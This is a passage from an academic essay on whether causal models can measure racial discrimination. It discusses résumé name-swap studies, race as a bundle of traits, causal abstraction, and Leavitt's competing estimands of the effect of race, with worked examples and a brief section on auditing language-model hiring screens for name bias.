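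Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that a researcher needs a moral theory to infer discrimination from such figures. They mention a study in which prosecutors were more likely to charge white people arrested for minor offences than Black people with the same charges and number of prior arrests. On the standard view, this is discrimination against white people. It might not be if a prosecutor may fairly discount a Black arrestee's prior arrests because the police arrest Black people too readily. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not say which view is right. They accept the conclusions of much research on discrimination, including résumé studies, but deny that sound statistical method alone supports them.

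They acknowledge that how much racial cues affect the interpretation of other facts is partly an empirical question, and they claim that perceptions of race and of other relevant features are "often" bound together. A recruiter may read a degree from an unfamiliar college differently depending on the applicant's name, but it is harder to see why the name would change what a typing speed of 80 words a minute means. The evidence they cite gives good reason to expect such effects in charging and hiring, but it does not show that every cue changes the meaning of every fact.

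### Whether anyone can isolate a name

Weinberger concedes that an experimenter cannot always change one racial or gendered signal without changing others. His example is a play that restaged the first presidential debate of 2016 with a man in Hillary Clinton's role and a woman in Donald Trump's. The actors copied the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. A smile means something different on a man than on a woman, so a fair test might have required changing the gestures too, and then perhaps the words. Weinberger thinks the question of how much gender mattered may have no meaningful answer in such a case.

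Weinberger regards a résumé as a much easier case because it contains few facts, and the experimenter can try to ensure that only the name reveals race. The test would fail if an employer could still infer the applicant's race from a college or a home address. Deciding what counts as a signal also requires knowledge of the society and a view about which responses are discriminatory. The published version of his paper, *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger 2023), keeps this point.

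Mossé and colleagues find this too optimistic. They cite evidence that a name alone can lead a reader to interpret an applicant's university, home town and work experience in racialised ways. They object to Greiner and Rubin's proposal on similar grounds, arguing that it moves the modularity problem from traits to perceptions. If schooling is part of race, beliefs about schooling will be part of perceiving race, and an analyst will find the perceptions as hard to separate as the traits.

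Some of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "isolate". A résumé study isolates the name if everything else on the page stays the same, which the experimenter can guarantee. It isolates perceived race only if everything else the reader thinks about the applicant stays the same, which the cascade makes unlikely. But the cascade starts with the name, so any resulting change in the reader's opinion of the applicant's university is part of the name's total effect on the callback, which is what Weinberger wants to measure. The objection is therefore weaker against his account than against Greiner and Rubin's, if their formula means that perceived race changes and no other perception does.

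Mossé and colleagues also argue that Weinberger's approach leads back to thin constructivism. To avoid the modularity problem entirely, he would have to treat names, universities, socioeconomic status and subordination all as signals of race, which leaves little besides appearance and ancestry as parts of race itself. This is a fair objection to his diagram as a general account of race, but it matters less for a particular résumé study, because the callback gap is the same whether a name is a signal of race or a part of it.

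Weinberger's account also implies that if the name matters only as a signal, another cue that conveys the same information about race should have the same effect. Researchers can test this, but Mossé and colleagues doubt that it will generally hold. Changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, would also change the race that readers infer, but it might affect callbacks by a different amount than changing "Greg" to "Jamal".

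### Algorithms that respond to names

Employers now use large language models to summarise and screen applications. Greiner and Rubin's method is hard to apply to these models because it is unclear whether they have a perception of race, and there is no obvious moment at which a model first perceives an applicant's race. Weinberger's method is easier to apply because it requires only that a name carry information about race and affect the output. Swapping names is also a direct test for proxy discrimination as Kilbertus and colleagues define it, with the name as the proxy.

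*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* applied the method of Kline, Rose and Walters to fourteen language models released over three years. Each model received paired résumés that differed only in the applicants' names. The direction of the bias reversed between generations of models. Only one of the fourteen favoured white-sounding names, so most did not reproduce the pattern found among human employers. That one model also favoured male names, while models that favoured Black-sounding names tended to favour female ones.

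An auditor can give a language model the same résumé under Jamal's name and under Greg's in separate sessions and observe both potential outcomes, repeating the exercise if the answers vary at random. Experiments on people do not allow this, because an employer cannot read a résumé, forget it and then read it again under another name. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore estimate only average effects. The audit shows how the model responds to those names in that task. To call this a response to race, the auditor must still assume that the names affect the model's answers only by signalling race.

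The wording of the task can affect a model's decisions as much as the applicants' names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who preregistered their analysis and tested job, loan and medical triage applications that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after statistical correction. Switching between rating and ranking applicants had effects as large as the demographic ones. A single audit, whether or not it finds bias, is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in a differently designed hiring system.

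The same paper also reports evidence against treating cues as interchangeable. Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues for one group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways, which supports Mossé and colleagues' doubt, at least for language models. An auditor who changes only names may miss a bias that a dialect or a home town would trigger. Other researchers have found that the prose of résumés can reveal demographic identity even after identifying details are removed, which makes the isolation Weinberger needs harder to achieve.

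*Bias in the Tails* (2026) comes closest to testing Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's claim about how cues colour other facts. Language models summarised synthetic résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, and the researchers separated each summary into facts from the résumé and evaluative framing. The bias came mainly from the framing. This resembles a prosecutor reading the same record in two ways, but the model's interpretation is written down, so an auditor can inspect it and transfer it to another applicant, which nobody can do with a prosecutor's impression of an arrestee. For example, the auditor could attach the summary written for Greg to Jamal's application and see whether the hiring recommendation still changed with the name.

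### Disadvantage from before the decision

Perceived race fits the complaint that a particular employer, prosecutor or model treated someone worse because of her perceived race, which is the core of disparate treatment. The method lets an analyst compare applicants with equal qualifications without first explaining how they got those qualifications. But it can't detect how race affected a person before the decision, because changing the name leaves that history the same.

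Hu illustrates the limit with an example that Jessica quotes in *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML*. Jamal is a student with a 3.7 grade average at a mostly Black high school. Hu asks whether his white counterpart is a Greg with the same average at the same school, a Greg whose average is 3.9 because of the gap between Black and white students' grades there, or a Greg with a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby. A name swap always selects the first Greg. This is reasonable for studying what the employer did with Jamal's application, but it treats any effect of race on his schooling as part of his qualifications.

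Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that even the distinction between past and present discrimination is misleading. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2022) found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white arrestees at similar rates when their charges, prior arrests and other recorded facts were the same. Gaebler and colleagues took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging, and noted that they had not measured discrimination in the arrests themselves. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that past discrimination also shapes what prosecutors think when they see a Black arrestee, so no statistical procedure can remove its influence from the charging decision.

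A prosecutor's beliefs about race can affect a decision made today even if, as critics rightly say, those beliefs have a long history. We can study how the prosecutor acted on them without also measuring what the police did earlier. The more serious problem is that a test based on perceived race leaves out the arrest. If officers arrested a Black man for something they would have ignored in a white man, a prosecutor who charges everyone with the same file at the same rate passes the harm on, and the test will not detect it.

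The mortgage lender's formula would pass a name-swap test too, because it uses neither the applicant's name nor her race. The test would also miss redlining, in which lenders treat mostly minority neighbourhoods differently without looking at any individual's race. Weinberger expressly sets redlining aside.

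## Breaking race into components, or modelling it as a summary of them

To detect redlining, a researcher would have to change the applicant's neighbourhood instead of her name. The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) make this possible in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* by treating race as a composite of many elements. A researcher picks the element that matters for her question and studies what happens when it changes. A press summary that Wasow (2015) quotes in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox* gives skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status as examples.

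### Studying one element at a time

Sen and Wasow describe two research designs. In the first, the researcher exposes decision-makers to a racial cue, either by sending them applicants from different racial groups or by changing something that is closely tied to race but not fixed, such as a name, a neighbourhood or a dialect. In the second, she compares members of one racial group who differ in a single element of race. For example, she might compare the sentences of darker- and lighter-skinned Black defendants convicted of the same offence.

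This approach avoids much of Holland's objection. Nobody can change the mortgage applicant's race at 30, but she can move to a different neighbourhood. The lecture slides *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025) make the general point that the elements of race take their values, or can change, after conception. Studying one element also makes the question more definite, because "had she lived across the river" specifies the change more precisely than "had she been white".

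The political scientist Tom Pepinsky welcomed the idea but doubted that researchers who use this approach manipulate race or its elements. In *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality* (2014), he suggests that they instead manipulate the conditions under which people encounter and understand race. This seems right for résumé studies, which change what an employer reads but not anyone's race or name. It fits less well with a housing programme that moves families to another part of town, because the move changes one of the elements of race.

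However, the effect of one element is not the effect of race, and *Which Effect of Race?* notes that Sen and Wasow set aside the effect of the whole category. It extends their metaphor of race as a bundle of sticks by comparing membership in a race, which rests on actual or presumed descent, to the string around the sticks. Comparisons within a group depend on this membership, because a researcher who compares darker- and lighter-skinned Black defendants must already have a way of deciding who is Black.

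Mossé and colleagues take Sen and Wasow to hold that racial discrimination occurs if any element of race causes worse treatment. Read literally, this definition means almost every lender discriminates, because lenders look at income and socioeconomic status is one of these elements. Someone therefore has to say which elements a lender may respond to.

### When changing one element changes the others

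The metaphor also suggests that a researcher can pull out one stick and leave the rest unchanged. Kohler-Hausmann objects that a category's meaning and effects may come from its parts and how they fit together. If so, changing one part can change what the others do. She compares race to nationality. Nobody could find the effect of being Germany rather than Uruguay by removing each country's history, institutions and language, because nothing would be left to have an effect.

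Kohler-Hausmann makes a similar objection to VanderWeele and Robinson, who asked how much of a racial gap in health would remain if Black families had the same distribution of incomes as white families. She asks why anyone should expect race to have the same relationship to health in a society that had changed so much.

A fine-grained causal model can accommodate part of this objection. Suppose an employer decides on callbacks by looking at an applicant's name and college, so that the callback rate is g(name, college). The effect of a name in this function can vary by college. For example, the employer may infer something different from a degree from Howard, a historically Black university, if the applicant is named Greg than if he is named Jamal.

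The equation cannot predict how g itself would change. If universities had never been segregated, employers would interpret both names and colleges differently, and today's callback rates would be a poor predictor of callback rates in that world. Kohler-Hausmann's objection is therefore strongest against studies that use the effect of one element to predict the results of large social reforms, and weaker when a court wants to know how one employer treated one applicant last year.

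### A bird that pecks at red

Sen and Wasow's metaphor does not specify how the sticks relate to the bundle. Mossé and colleagues aim to make this precise using *causal abstraction*, a formal relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2019) trace the idea to a 2017 definition by Rubenstein and colleagues and develop stricter versions of it. In one of their examples, a political scientist can explain an election through individual voters or through groups such as blue-collar workers in the Midwest. The hard part is to say when the simpler model is faithful to the detailed one.

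Mossé and colleagues explain their answer with the bird that pecks at anything red. It has four parts:

1. *A fine-grained model.* An arrow runs from an object's shade (crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise) to whether the bird pecks.
2. *A coarse model.* An arrow runs from the object's colour (red or blue) to whether the bird pecks.
3. *An alignment*, written τ, which maps values in the fine-grained model to values in the coarse one. It sends crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.
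4. *Causal consistency.* Intervening in the fine-grained model and then summarising the result with τ must give the same answer as summarising the intervention with τ and then carrying it out in the coarse model.

The two models are consistent if their results agree for every change of shade. Changing a crimson object's shade to cyan stops the bird pecking, which τ summarises as "blue, no peck". Under τ, the same intervention becomes changing the colour to blue, and the coarse model also predicts no peck. The results agree for every other change of shade too.

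With I for an intervention in the fine-grained model, P_low(I) for the probabilities that result from it, and P_high for the probabilities in the coarse model, the condition is:

τ(P_low(I)) = P_high(τ(I)) for every intervention I

If the consistency condition holds, the coarse model is an *abstraction* of the fine-grained one. An alignment alone guarantees very little, since any model can be aligned with any other. Grouping crimson with cyan and scarlet with turquoise, for example, still gives an alignment. But painting an object crimson makes the bird peck and painting it cyan does not, so no coarse model that uses these groups could be consistent.

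Consistency also explains when a vague intervention is harmless. "Paint it red" does not specify a shade, but the shade makes no difference to this bird. Similarly, in Pearl's example, a given tyre pressure gives the same ride however the driver reached it. Total cholesterol in Tolbert's example is different because its effect depends on the mix of LDL and HDL.

### Race in one model and its parts in another

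Mossé and colleagues apply the same structure to race and gender. The fine-grained model contains traits such as a person's name, dress, education and work history. The coarse model contains race or gender, along with any causes and effects that are not part of the category. The alignment defines which combinations of traits make someone a member of which group.

An alignment can require several traits to change before a person's group changes. Mossé and colleagues imagine someone who has identified as a man and then changes her name from Andrew to Anne, adopts new pronouns, starts wearing skirts and make-up, and enrols at a women's college. Together these changes plausibly amount to a change of gender, although no single change need be necessary or sufficient. A thin constructivist can also use the framework, with an alignment based only on ancestry and appearance.

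This answers the argument that a category and its parts cannot appear in one causal diagram without violating modularity. Mossé and colleagues accept that they cannot, but reject the further assumption that all the relevant variables must go in one diagram, which they call the *Single-Level Assumption*. Modularity has to hold among the traits in the fine-grained model and among the variables in the coarse model, but not between race and neighbourhood, because no model contains both. The alignment, rather than a causal arrow, represents their relation.

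In the bird example, an analyst can change the shade in one model or the colour in the other, but she cannot specify the impossible combination of blue and crimson. The alignment ensures that any change of colour also changes the shade.

On this account, race causes an outcome if changing a person's race by changing the traits that make it up changes the outcome. Such causation is necessary for discrimination but not sufficient. If income is part of race, then race causes the decisions of a lender who looks only at income, but it does not follow that the lender discriminates.

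### A name and a college

Whether the effect of race is a single number depends on causal consistency. Suppose an employer reads résumés that differ only in the applicant's name and college, and a fine-grained model gives the callback rate for each combination. To align these combinations with race, an analyst follows Mossé and colleagues' suggestion to assign each résumé the race most common among the people who could have sent it. She finds that most of the Gregs who attended the historically Black college are Black.

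| Name | College | Race under the alignment | Callback rate | Difference from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg | Mostly white | White | 20% | |
| Jamal | Mostly white | Black | 17% | −3 points |
| Greg | Historically Black | Black | 12% | −8 points |
| Jamal | Historically Black | Black | 10% | −10 points |

Changing the name lowers callbacks by 3 points, and changing the college lowers them by 8. Under the alignment, both are changes from white to Black. The coarse model can have only one callback rate for Black applicants, but that rate would have to be 17%, 12% and 10% at once. The alignment is therefore not causally consistent, and the instruction do(race = Black) has no definite result.

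Mossé and colleagues allow for approximate consistency, in which the two routes may differ by less than some tolerance ε. The analyst gets the closest fit here by setting the rate for Black applicants at 13.5%, halfway between the highest and lowest rates. This is 3.5 points from the rate for two of the three résumés, so the coarse model passes only if ε is larger than 3.5 points. The effect of race would then be 6.5 points, which does not match the difference for any résumé in the table.

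She could instead combine the three differences into one figure. A plain average gives 7 points and the maximum gives 10. She could also weight each difference by how common that kind of résumé is among the employer's Black applicants:

- If 80% of them resemble the second row, 10% the third and 10% the fourth, the effect is 4.2 points.
- If 20% resemble the second row, 20% the third and 60% the fourth, the effect is 8.2 points.

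The employer treats every résumé the same way in both cases, but the effect of race almost doubles because different people applied. Beckers and Halpern saw a related danger in the definition they started from, and one of their stricter versions rules out models whose differences disappear only under a convenient choice of probabilities.

Mossé and colleagues say that the choice of weights is partly moral. An average reflects the view that a theory should capture the typical experience. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw argued in 1989 that sex discrimination law should pay attention to the experience of Black women, which an average over all women can hide. Mossé and colleagues suggest that someone persuaded by Crenshaw might use the maximum or a geometric mean. The maximum suits her argument, but the geometric mean is an odd choice because it is never higher than the plain average. Here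 it gives 6.2 points, and it would fall to zero if any one of the changes had no effect, however harmful the others were.

### Repairing the alignment

The analyst can get closer to consistency by dividing the coarse variable more finely. If she splits Black applicants by college, the rate is 17% for those from the mostly white college and either 10% or 12% for the others. Setting the second rate at 11% leaves an error of only 1 percentage point. Mossé and colleagues describe the same remedy for gender. If employers treat gender-conforming and gender-nonconforming men very differently, a model that groups all men together will not be very consistent, and one with separate values for the two groups will do better. But each division makes the coarse model less of a summary, and giving every résumé its own value would just reproduce the fine-grained model.

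Another repair is to stop counting college as part of race. She classifies the résumés by name alone and adds college to the coarse model as a separate variable. Race now lowers callbacks by 3 points at the mostly white college and by 2 points at the historically Black one, and the alignment is perfectly consistent. This is close to the thin account of race.

An analyst can therefore improve consistency by removing troublesome traits from race, so consistency alone is not evidence about what race is. Mossé and colleagues do not claim that it is. They also require an alignment to be a plausible account of what makes up the category, and they leave theorists of race and gender to say which accounts are plausible. If two analysts disagree about whether a college is part of race, they can state their disagreement exactly but cannot settle it by calculation.

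### What a résumé study measures

The framework gives an exact statement of what a résumé study has to assume. Mossé and colleagues use a second alignment for this, which discards every trait that does not appear on the résumé. Discarding them is harmless because the employer sees nothing else. If the alignment for race is consistent as well, then:

P(callback | do(race = white)) − P(callback | do(race = Black)) = P(callback | do(Greg's résumé)) − P(callback | do(Jamal's résumé))

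The experiment measures the right-hand side of the equation, which is 3 points in the invented case. The left-hand side has no definite value, so the study has measured only the effect of a name at one college. Mossé and colleagues treat it as an open question whether changing only what is on a résumé ever satisfies the equation.

Even with a consistent alignment, the experiment might compare the wrong people. If few people called Jamal attend the mostly white college, swapping the name compares a typical white applicant with an unusual Black one. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann called such interventions strange. Mossé and colleagues reply that a comparison can matter even when the people compared are not typical. There may be few women engineers, but an auditor who thinks they should have the same opportunities as men with the same training has a good reason to compare the two.

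To conclude from a finding of no difference that an employer does not discriminate, an auditor must make the stronger assumption that no other comparison matters. Suppose a second employer ignores names but never calls anyone from the historically Black college. An auditor who swaps names will find no difference, and she can clear the employer only if she has already decided that how it treats applicants from the college is irrelevant to racial discrimination. Mossé and colleagues add that an employer might discriminate only at the interview, or by an amount that is too small for a study to detect but adds up over a career.

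The framework also separates deciding what belongs to a category from deciding what to vary, two decisions that experimenters tend to conflate. For example, an experimenter might send trained actors to job interviews with identical résumés and answers. To compare gender-nonconforming men with gender-conforming women, she puts all the actors in skirts. In a single diagram, holding dress constant while changing gender implies that dress is separate from gender. That assumption is awkward because the point of her study is that society has different rules about dress for women and men. With two models, she can treat dress as part of gender and still hold it constant to learn how employers treat men and women who dress alike.

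### One alignment for every setting

The traits that make up race may differ from place to place. Wasow and Sen's slides contrast Haiti, where skin tone matters more than racial category, with Guatemala, where it matters less. An alignment that works for employers in one country could fail in the other. Mossé and colleagues leave open whether any plausible alignment is approximately consistent across settings, and they cite Tolbert's doubt that the effects of race are uniform enough for racial categories to explain much. They suggest that larger errors might be acceptable in a broad explanation of society than in an account of one labour market.

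Even in one country, researchers assign people to races in several ways. A long-running American survey that began in 1979 recorded both how respondents identified themselves and how others classified them. In *A Roadmap for Inequality Research*, Williams-Baron and Saperstein used it to study five measures of inequality and report that inconsistencies between measures of race can lead to different conclusions. Anyone proposing an alignment would have to specify which measure of race it should match.

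Rose's model of discrimination suggests a further difficulty. Decision-makers in the model use the traits they observe both to judge a person's race and to decide how to treat her. Two employers who read the same résumé may therefore classify the applicant's race differently. If what matters is the race each employer perceives, an analyst who uses one alignment for both will misdescribe at least one of them. Mossé and colleagues can reply that their subject is the applicant's race, not the employer's opinion of it, though their framework would accommodate either.

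### How much of the objection survives

Mossé and colleagues convincingly answer the broad claim that causal models cannot represent racial discrimination. A coarse model can include race as a socially constructed category that has effects, without assuming that race is a biological essence. But Mossé and colleagues accept the narrower claim that no diagram can separate the effect of race from the effects of its own parts, and their coarse model leaves out every trait that is part of race.

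That matters for the fairness definitions because they put race and its mediators in the same diagram. In the example of the lender who requires 100 points and the applicant who has 90, suppose that race is made up of ancestry, appearance, income and neighbourhood. As before, a higher income adds 8 points and a richer neighbourhood adds 12. Many white people have low incomes or live in poor neighbourhoods, so the applicant could have been white in several ways.

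| What changes | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry and appearance | 90 | Refused |
| Ancestry, appearance and income | 98 | Refused |
| Ancestry, appearance and neighbourhood | 102 | Approved |
| All four | 110 | Approved |

Counterfactual fairness requires the prediction the applicant would have received had she been white, and the coarse model cannot supply one because the alignment is not consistent for this lender. An analyst could average the four scores, which gives exactly 100 and approves the loan, but would need a reason to weight them equally, since slightly more weight on the first row would lead to refusal.

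Path-specific fairness changes more. An analyst who wants the direct effect of race would normally change race and hold neighbourhood and income at their actual values. She can still do this calculation in the fine-grained model, and it gives the first row of the table. But she can no longer call the result the part of race's effect that bypasses neighbourhood, since neighbourhood is part of race. She has changed some parts of the applicant's race and held others constant, much as the experimenter did with skirts. She has to justify that comparison on the grounds that it is the fair one, and someone who thinks lenders should answer for redlining has reason to choose the third row instead.

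Kohler-Hausmann could accept almost all of this. She denies that race has an effect of its own once its parts are held constant, and under a thick alignment Mossé and colleagues do not claim it has one. The alignment supplies the account of race she asks for, and a moral theory guides the choice of weights and comparisons. They still disagree about whether discrimination is a causal notion. Mossé and colleagues treat causation as necessary for discrimination, and with the fine-grained model they can draw on some experimental evidence, since an experimenter can measure how an employer responds to each combination of traits without first settling what race is.

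The reply also assumes that race can be described in terms of more basic traits. Mossé and colleagues consider the possibility that race, gender and class constitute one another, with no more basic traits beneath them, but mostly set it aside. They suggest that an analyst might model gender as a summary that includes race in one study, and race as a summary that includes gender in another. A less drastic version of the worry applies to ordinary traits. "Historically Black college" describes a school in terms of race. An analyst can write "Howard" instead, but employers respond to Howard partly because of what they believe about race. Those beliefs are then part of g, the equation that links a résumé to a callback, which the model takes as given.

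## Letting associated traits change along with race

In a résumé study, researchers change the applicant's name and keep the rest of the résumé the same. They usually defend this as necessary for causal inference. If an employer saw Jamal with one college and Greg with another, nobody could tell whether the employer had responded to the name or to the college. Thomas Leavitt thinks this defence confuses the question of which effect to measure with the question of whether an experiment can measure it. In *Which Effect of Race?*, a paper from July 2026, he argues that holding everything else equal isolates one effect of race among several, and that the same experiment can measure the others just as reliably.

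His opening example is an experiment in which Adida, Laitin and Valfort sent French employers résumés from applicants of Senegalese origin, varying only whether the applicant seemed to be Muslim or Christian. Those who seemed Muslim got fewer positive responses. The design isolates religion, but the public debate in France mostly compares Muslims of North African origin with Christians of European origin, and neither group appears in the experiment. A researcher who wants to know how employers treat those two groups has to let origin and language change along with religion.

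### Why membership can stay fixed

Sen and Wasow study one element of race at a time rather than the whole category. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann keep the whole category but deny that a comparison with everything else held equal can measure its effect. Leavitt thinks both sides assume that a causal effect requires holding all else equal, and he rejects that assumption.

Like Greiner and Rubin, he does not ask what would happen to a person whose race changed. He asks how one decision-maker would respond to two different people. A prosecutor might read a file on a Black arrestee from Brownsville or a file on a white arrestee from the Upper East Side, a rich and mostly white part of Manhattan. With 1 for Black, 0 for white, and v and v′ for the other facts in the two files, the effect on prosecutor i is:

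yᵢ(1, v) − yᵢ(0, v′)

Both terms are potential outcomes for the same prosecutor, so their difference is a causal effect even though the files differ in more than race. The usual comparison is the special case where v = v′.

This works only if a person's race can stay fixed while the other facts vary. Leavitt thinks it can, because nearly all accounts of race tie membership to descent, actual or presumed. A white man arrested in Brownsville is still white, though his race may surprise the prosecutor. Any race can therefore occur with any neighbourhood and any prior record, even if some combinations are unusual.

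Leavitt still wants to accommodate thick constructivism. He takes a racial category to consist of membership and the traits that membership makes more likely, so some members are more typical than others. Neighbourhood is then part of the category, but no individual's race depends on her address. This reading suits constructivist arguments about categories, but it fits less well with accounts of individuals, such as Taylor's. It also does not carry over directly to gender, because descent does not make anyone a woman. Applying the method to gender would require another fixed criterion, such as sex at birth, and many constructivists would object to that.

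### Three effects of race

Each pair of v and v′ gives a different contrast between a Black and a white file, so a researcher has to combine the contrasts into one figure. Her *estimand*, the precisely defined quantity she sets out to estimate, depends on how she weights them. The symbols ȳ(1, v) and ȳ(0, v) denote the average response of all the decision-makers to a Black and a white file, respectively, containing facts v. The weights ρ(v) apply to both races, while q₁(v) and q₀(v) follow the distribution of v among Black and white people, respectively.

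The *all-else-equal effect* compares files that differ only in race and then averages the differences:

Σ [ȳ(1, v) − ȳ(0, v)] ρ(v), summed over all values of v

The *within-race effect* first averages over each group's own distribution and then takes the difference:

Σ ȳ(1, v) q₁(v) − Σ ȳ(0, v) q₀(v)

A *mixed effect* divides the facts into some that the researcher holds fixed, f, and some that she leaves free, r:

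Σ ρ(f) [Σ ȳ(1, f, r) q₁(r | f) − Σ ȳ(0, f, r) q₀(r | f)]

The outer sum runs over f and the inner sums run over r. The weights on f are the same for both races, but the remaining facts at each value of f follow each group's own distribution.

Leavitt uses an invented distribution of arrest files to show how far these can diverge. Suppose prosecutors ignore race. They charge arrestees at a baseline rate of 30%, which rises by 10 percentage points if the arrest took place in a disadvantaged neighbourhood and by 20 points if the arrestee has an extensive record.

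| Neighbourhood | Extensive record | Charging rate for either race | Share of Black arrestees | Share of white arrestees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged | Yes | 60% | 60% | 5% |
| Disadvantaged | No | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Other | Yes | 50% | 15% | 15% |
| Other | No | 30% | 5% | 60% |

The all-else-equal effect is zero, because race makes no difference in any row. Weighting the rates by each group's own shares gives 53% for Black arrestees and 36.5% for white ones, so the within-race effect is 16.5 points. To find a mixed effect that holds the record fixed, the researcher compares people with the same record. Whatever the record, 80% of the Black arrestees and 25% of the white ones come from disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Multiplying this 55-point difference by the 10-point penalty gives a mixed effect of 5.5 points.

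The all-else-equal and within-race effects are the same if the two groups have the same distribution of traits, or if the decision-makers' responses do not depend on those traits. Otherwise the researcher has to choose between them, and any single set of weights has a drawback. Only the two middle rows of the table are reasonably common in both groups, and they cover 35% of each. If she puts all the weight on those rows, she ignores most arrestees. If she spreads it over all four rows, she gives weight to white arrestees with an extensive record in a disadvantaged neighbourhood, who make up 5% of their group.

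Health researchers already use mixed effects. In 2002, the US Institute of Medicine excluded differences due to clinical need or patients' preferences from its definition of racial disparity in health care. McGuire and colleagues applied the definition by holding health status fixed across racial groups while letting socioeconomic status follow each group's own distribution. The disparity therefore includes worse care that Black patients get because they are poor, but not reduced care that they get because they are healthier.

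### What random assignment has to do

The worry about Jamal's and Greg's colleges was that the study could not separate the two influences. Leavitt replies that researchers use "confounding" for two different things and need to remove only one of them.

The first is a link between the files and the prosecutors who read them. If prosecutors in heavily policed boroughs were both more likely to receive files on Black arrestees and more likely to press charges, the results would mix the effect of the file with differences between prosecutors. Random assignment prevents this if every prosecutor has the same chance of receiving each kind of file.

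The second is a link between race and the other facts in the files. An experimenter could make most of the Black files come from Brownsville and most of the white ones from elsewhere. This would not bias her estimates, provided that every combination she cares about appears in the files. She would estimate the average response to each kind of file and then apply her chosen weights. Making race independent of the other facts matters only if she takes the weights from the mix of files in her design. If she does both, she gets the all-else-equal effect without having decided on it.

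De la Cuesta and colleagues reviewed articles that used conjoint experiments, which vary several traits of a fictitious person at once. In 88% of the articles, researchers assigned the same probability to every value of each trait. Fewer than 4% included a theoretical reason for the choice of distribution in the main text.

The argument holds for experiments that vary the relevant traits. If every applicant in a résumé study attended the same college, the study cannot estimate a within-race effect that includes college, because it has no data on responses to other colleges.

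### Cues that change several perceptions

An experimenter who writes a full file controls which facts vary with race. She loses that control if she changes only a name and the reader infers the rest. Leavitt defines a separate estimand for this case, the *natural race effect among compliers*. Compliers are the decision-makers who would think the applicant Black after reading one name and white after reading the other. If vᵢ(1) and vᵢ(0) stand for everything else that person i would infer from the two names, the effect is the average over compliers of:

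yᵢ(1, vᵢ(1)) − yᵢ(0, vᵢ(0))

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argued that racial cues change how people read other facts. Leavitt accepts this and includes it in the effect he measures. If a recruiter takes the name "Jamal" to suggest that an applicant is Black and from a poorer background, her reactions to both count as part of that effect.

This is the same calculation that divided a 3-point gap in callbacks by 0.6, the share of recruiters for whom the name changed the perceived race, to get a 5-point effect. The name may now affect callbacks through anything recruiters infer from it, not only perceived race. But the method assumes that recruiters whose perception of race does not change infer nothing else from the name either. Suppose instead that the other 40% call Jamal back 1 point less often because his name suggests poverty to them. They account for 0.4 of the 3 points, so the effect among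 compliers is 2.6/0.6, or about 4.3 points.

Many researchers impose the stricter condition that the name should change only readers' perceptions of race. Leavitt proves that, for compliers, this condition helps only researchers who want the all-else-equal effect. Researchers who relax it no longer choose which traits vary, because that depends on what each reader infers.

### Hispanic voters and Spanish accents

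Leavitt tests the framework on an experiment by Zárate, Quezada-Llanes and Armenta (2024), who played a campaign speech to a national sample of US Hispanic adults. A written introduction presented the candidate either as Josh Martin, who is white, or as Josué Martínez, who is Latino. The speech was entirely in English, or it included two sentences of Spanish in either an American or a native accent. One voice actor made all the recordings, and each respondent heard one. Respondents then rated the candidate on an index from 0 to 1 that combined whether they intended to vote for him, trusted him, liked him and felt that he represented them.

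To find out whether they preferred the Hispanic candidate, Leavitt compares the two Spanish versions. He bases his weights on the 49 Anglo and 77 Hispanic candidates for the US House who aired advertisements in Spanish between 2010 and 2018.

| Candidate | Mean rating, non-native Spanish | Mean rating, native Spanish | Weight, non-native | Weight, native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
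| Hispanic | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Common weights | | | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The common weights combine the two groups in proportion to their numbers. The two effects are then:

- all-else-equal effect = 0.48 × (0.49 − 0.49) + 0.52 × (0.62 − 0.63) ≈ −0.01
- within-race effect = (0.17 × 0.49 + 0.83 × 0.62) − (0.96 × 0.49 + 0.04 × 0.63) ≈ 0.598 − 0.496 ≈ 0.10

The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.03 for the all-else-equal effect and from 0.04 to 0.15 for the within-race effect. The same experiment therefore shows no preference for the Hispanic candidate by the first measure and a clear preference by the second. Leavitt concludes that respondents reward a Hispanic candidate, but only one who speaks Spanish the way Hispanic candidates usually do.

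The ratings also fit a simpler description, that respondents liked a native accent regardless of the candidate's ethnicity. If they had given every speaker with a native accent 0.62 and every other speaker 0.49, the within-race effect would still be (0.83 − 0.04) × 0.13, or 0.10. So the whole effect comes from the accent, and whether to call it a preference for Hispanic candidates depends on whether a native accent is part of what makes a candidate Hispanic.

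The experiment by Zárate and colleagues offers some evidence that accent affects how people classify a speaker's race. Respondents were asked what race they thought the candidate was. When Josh Martin spoke English, 8% thought he was Hispanic, and when he spoke Spanish with a native accent, 35% did, although the introduction had told them he was white. When Josué Martínez spoke Spanish with an American accent, 35% thought he was white, compared with 6% when he spoke English.

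The weights deserve some caution because four per cent of 49 Anglo candidates is about two people. The confidence intervals were also calculated with the weights fixed, so they do not include uncertainty about the weights.

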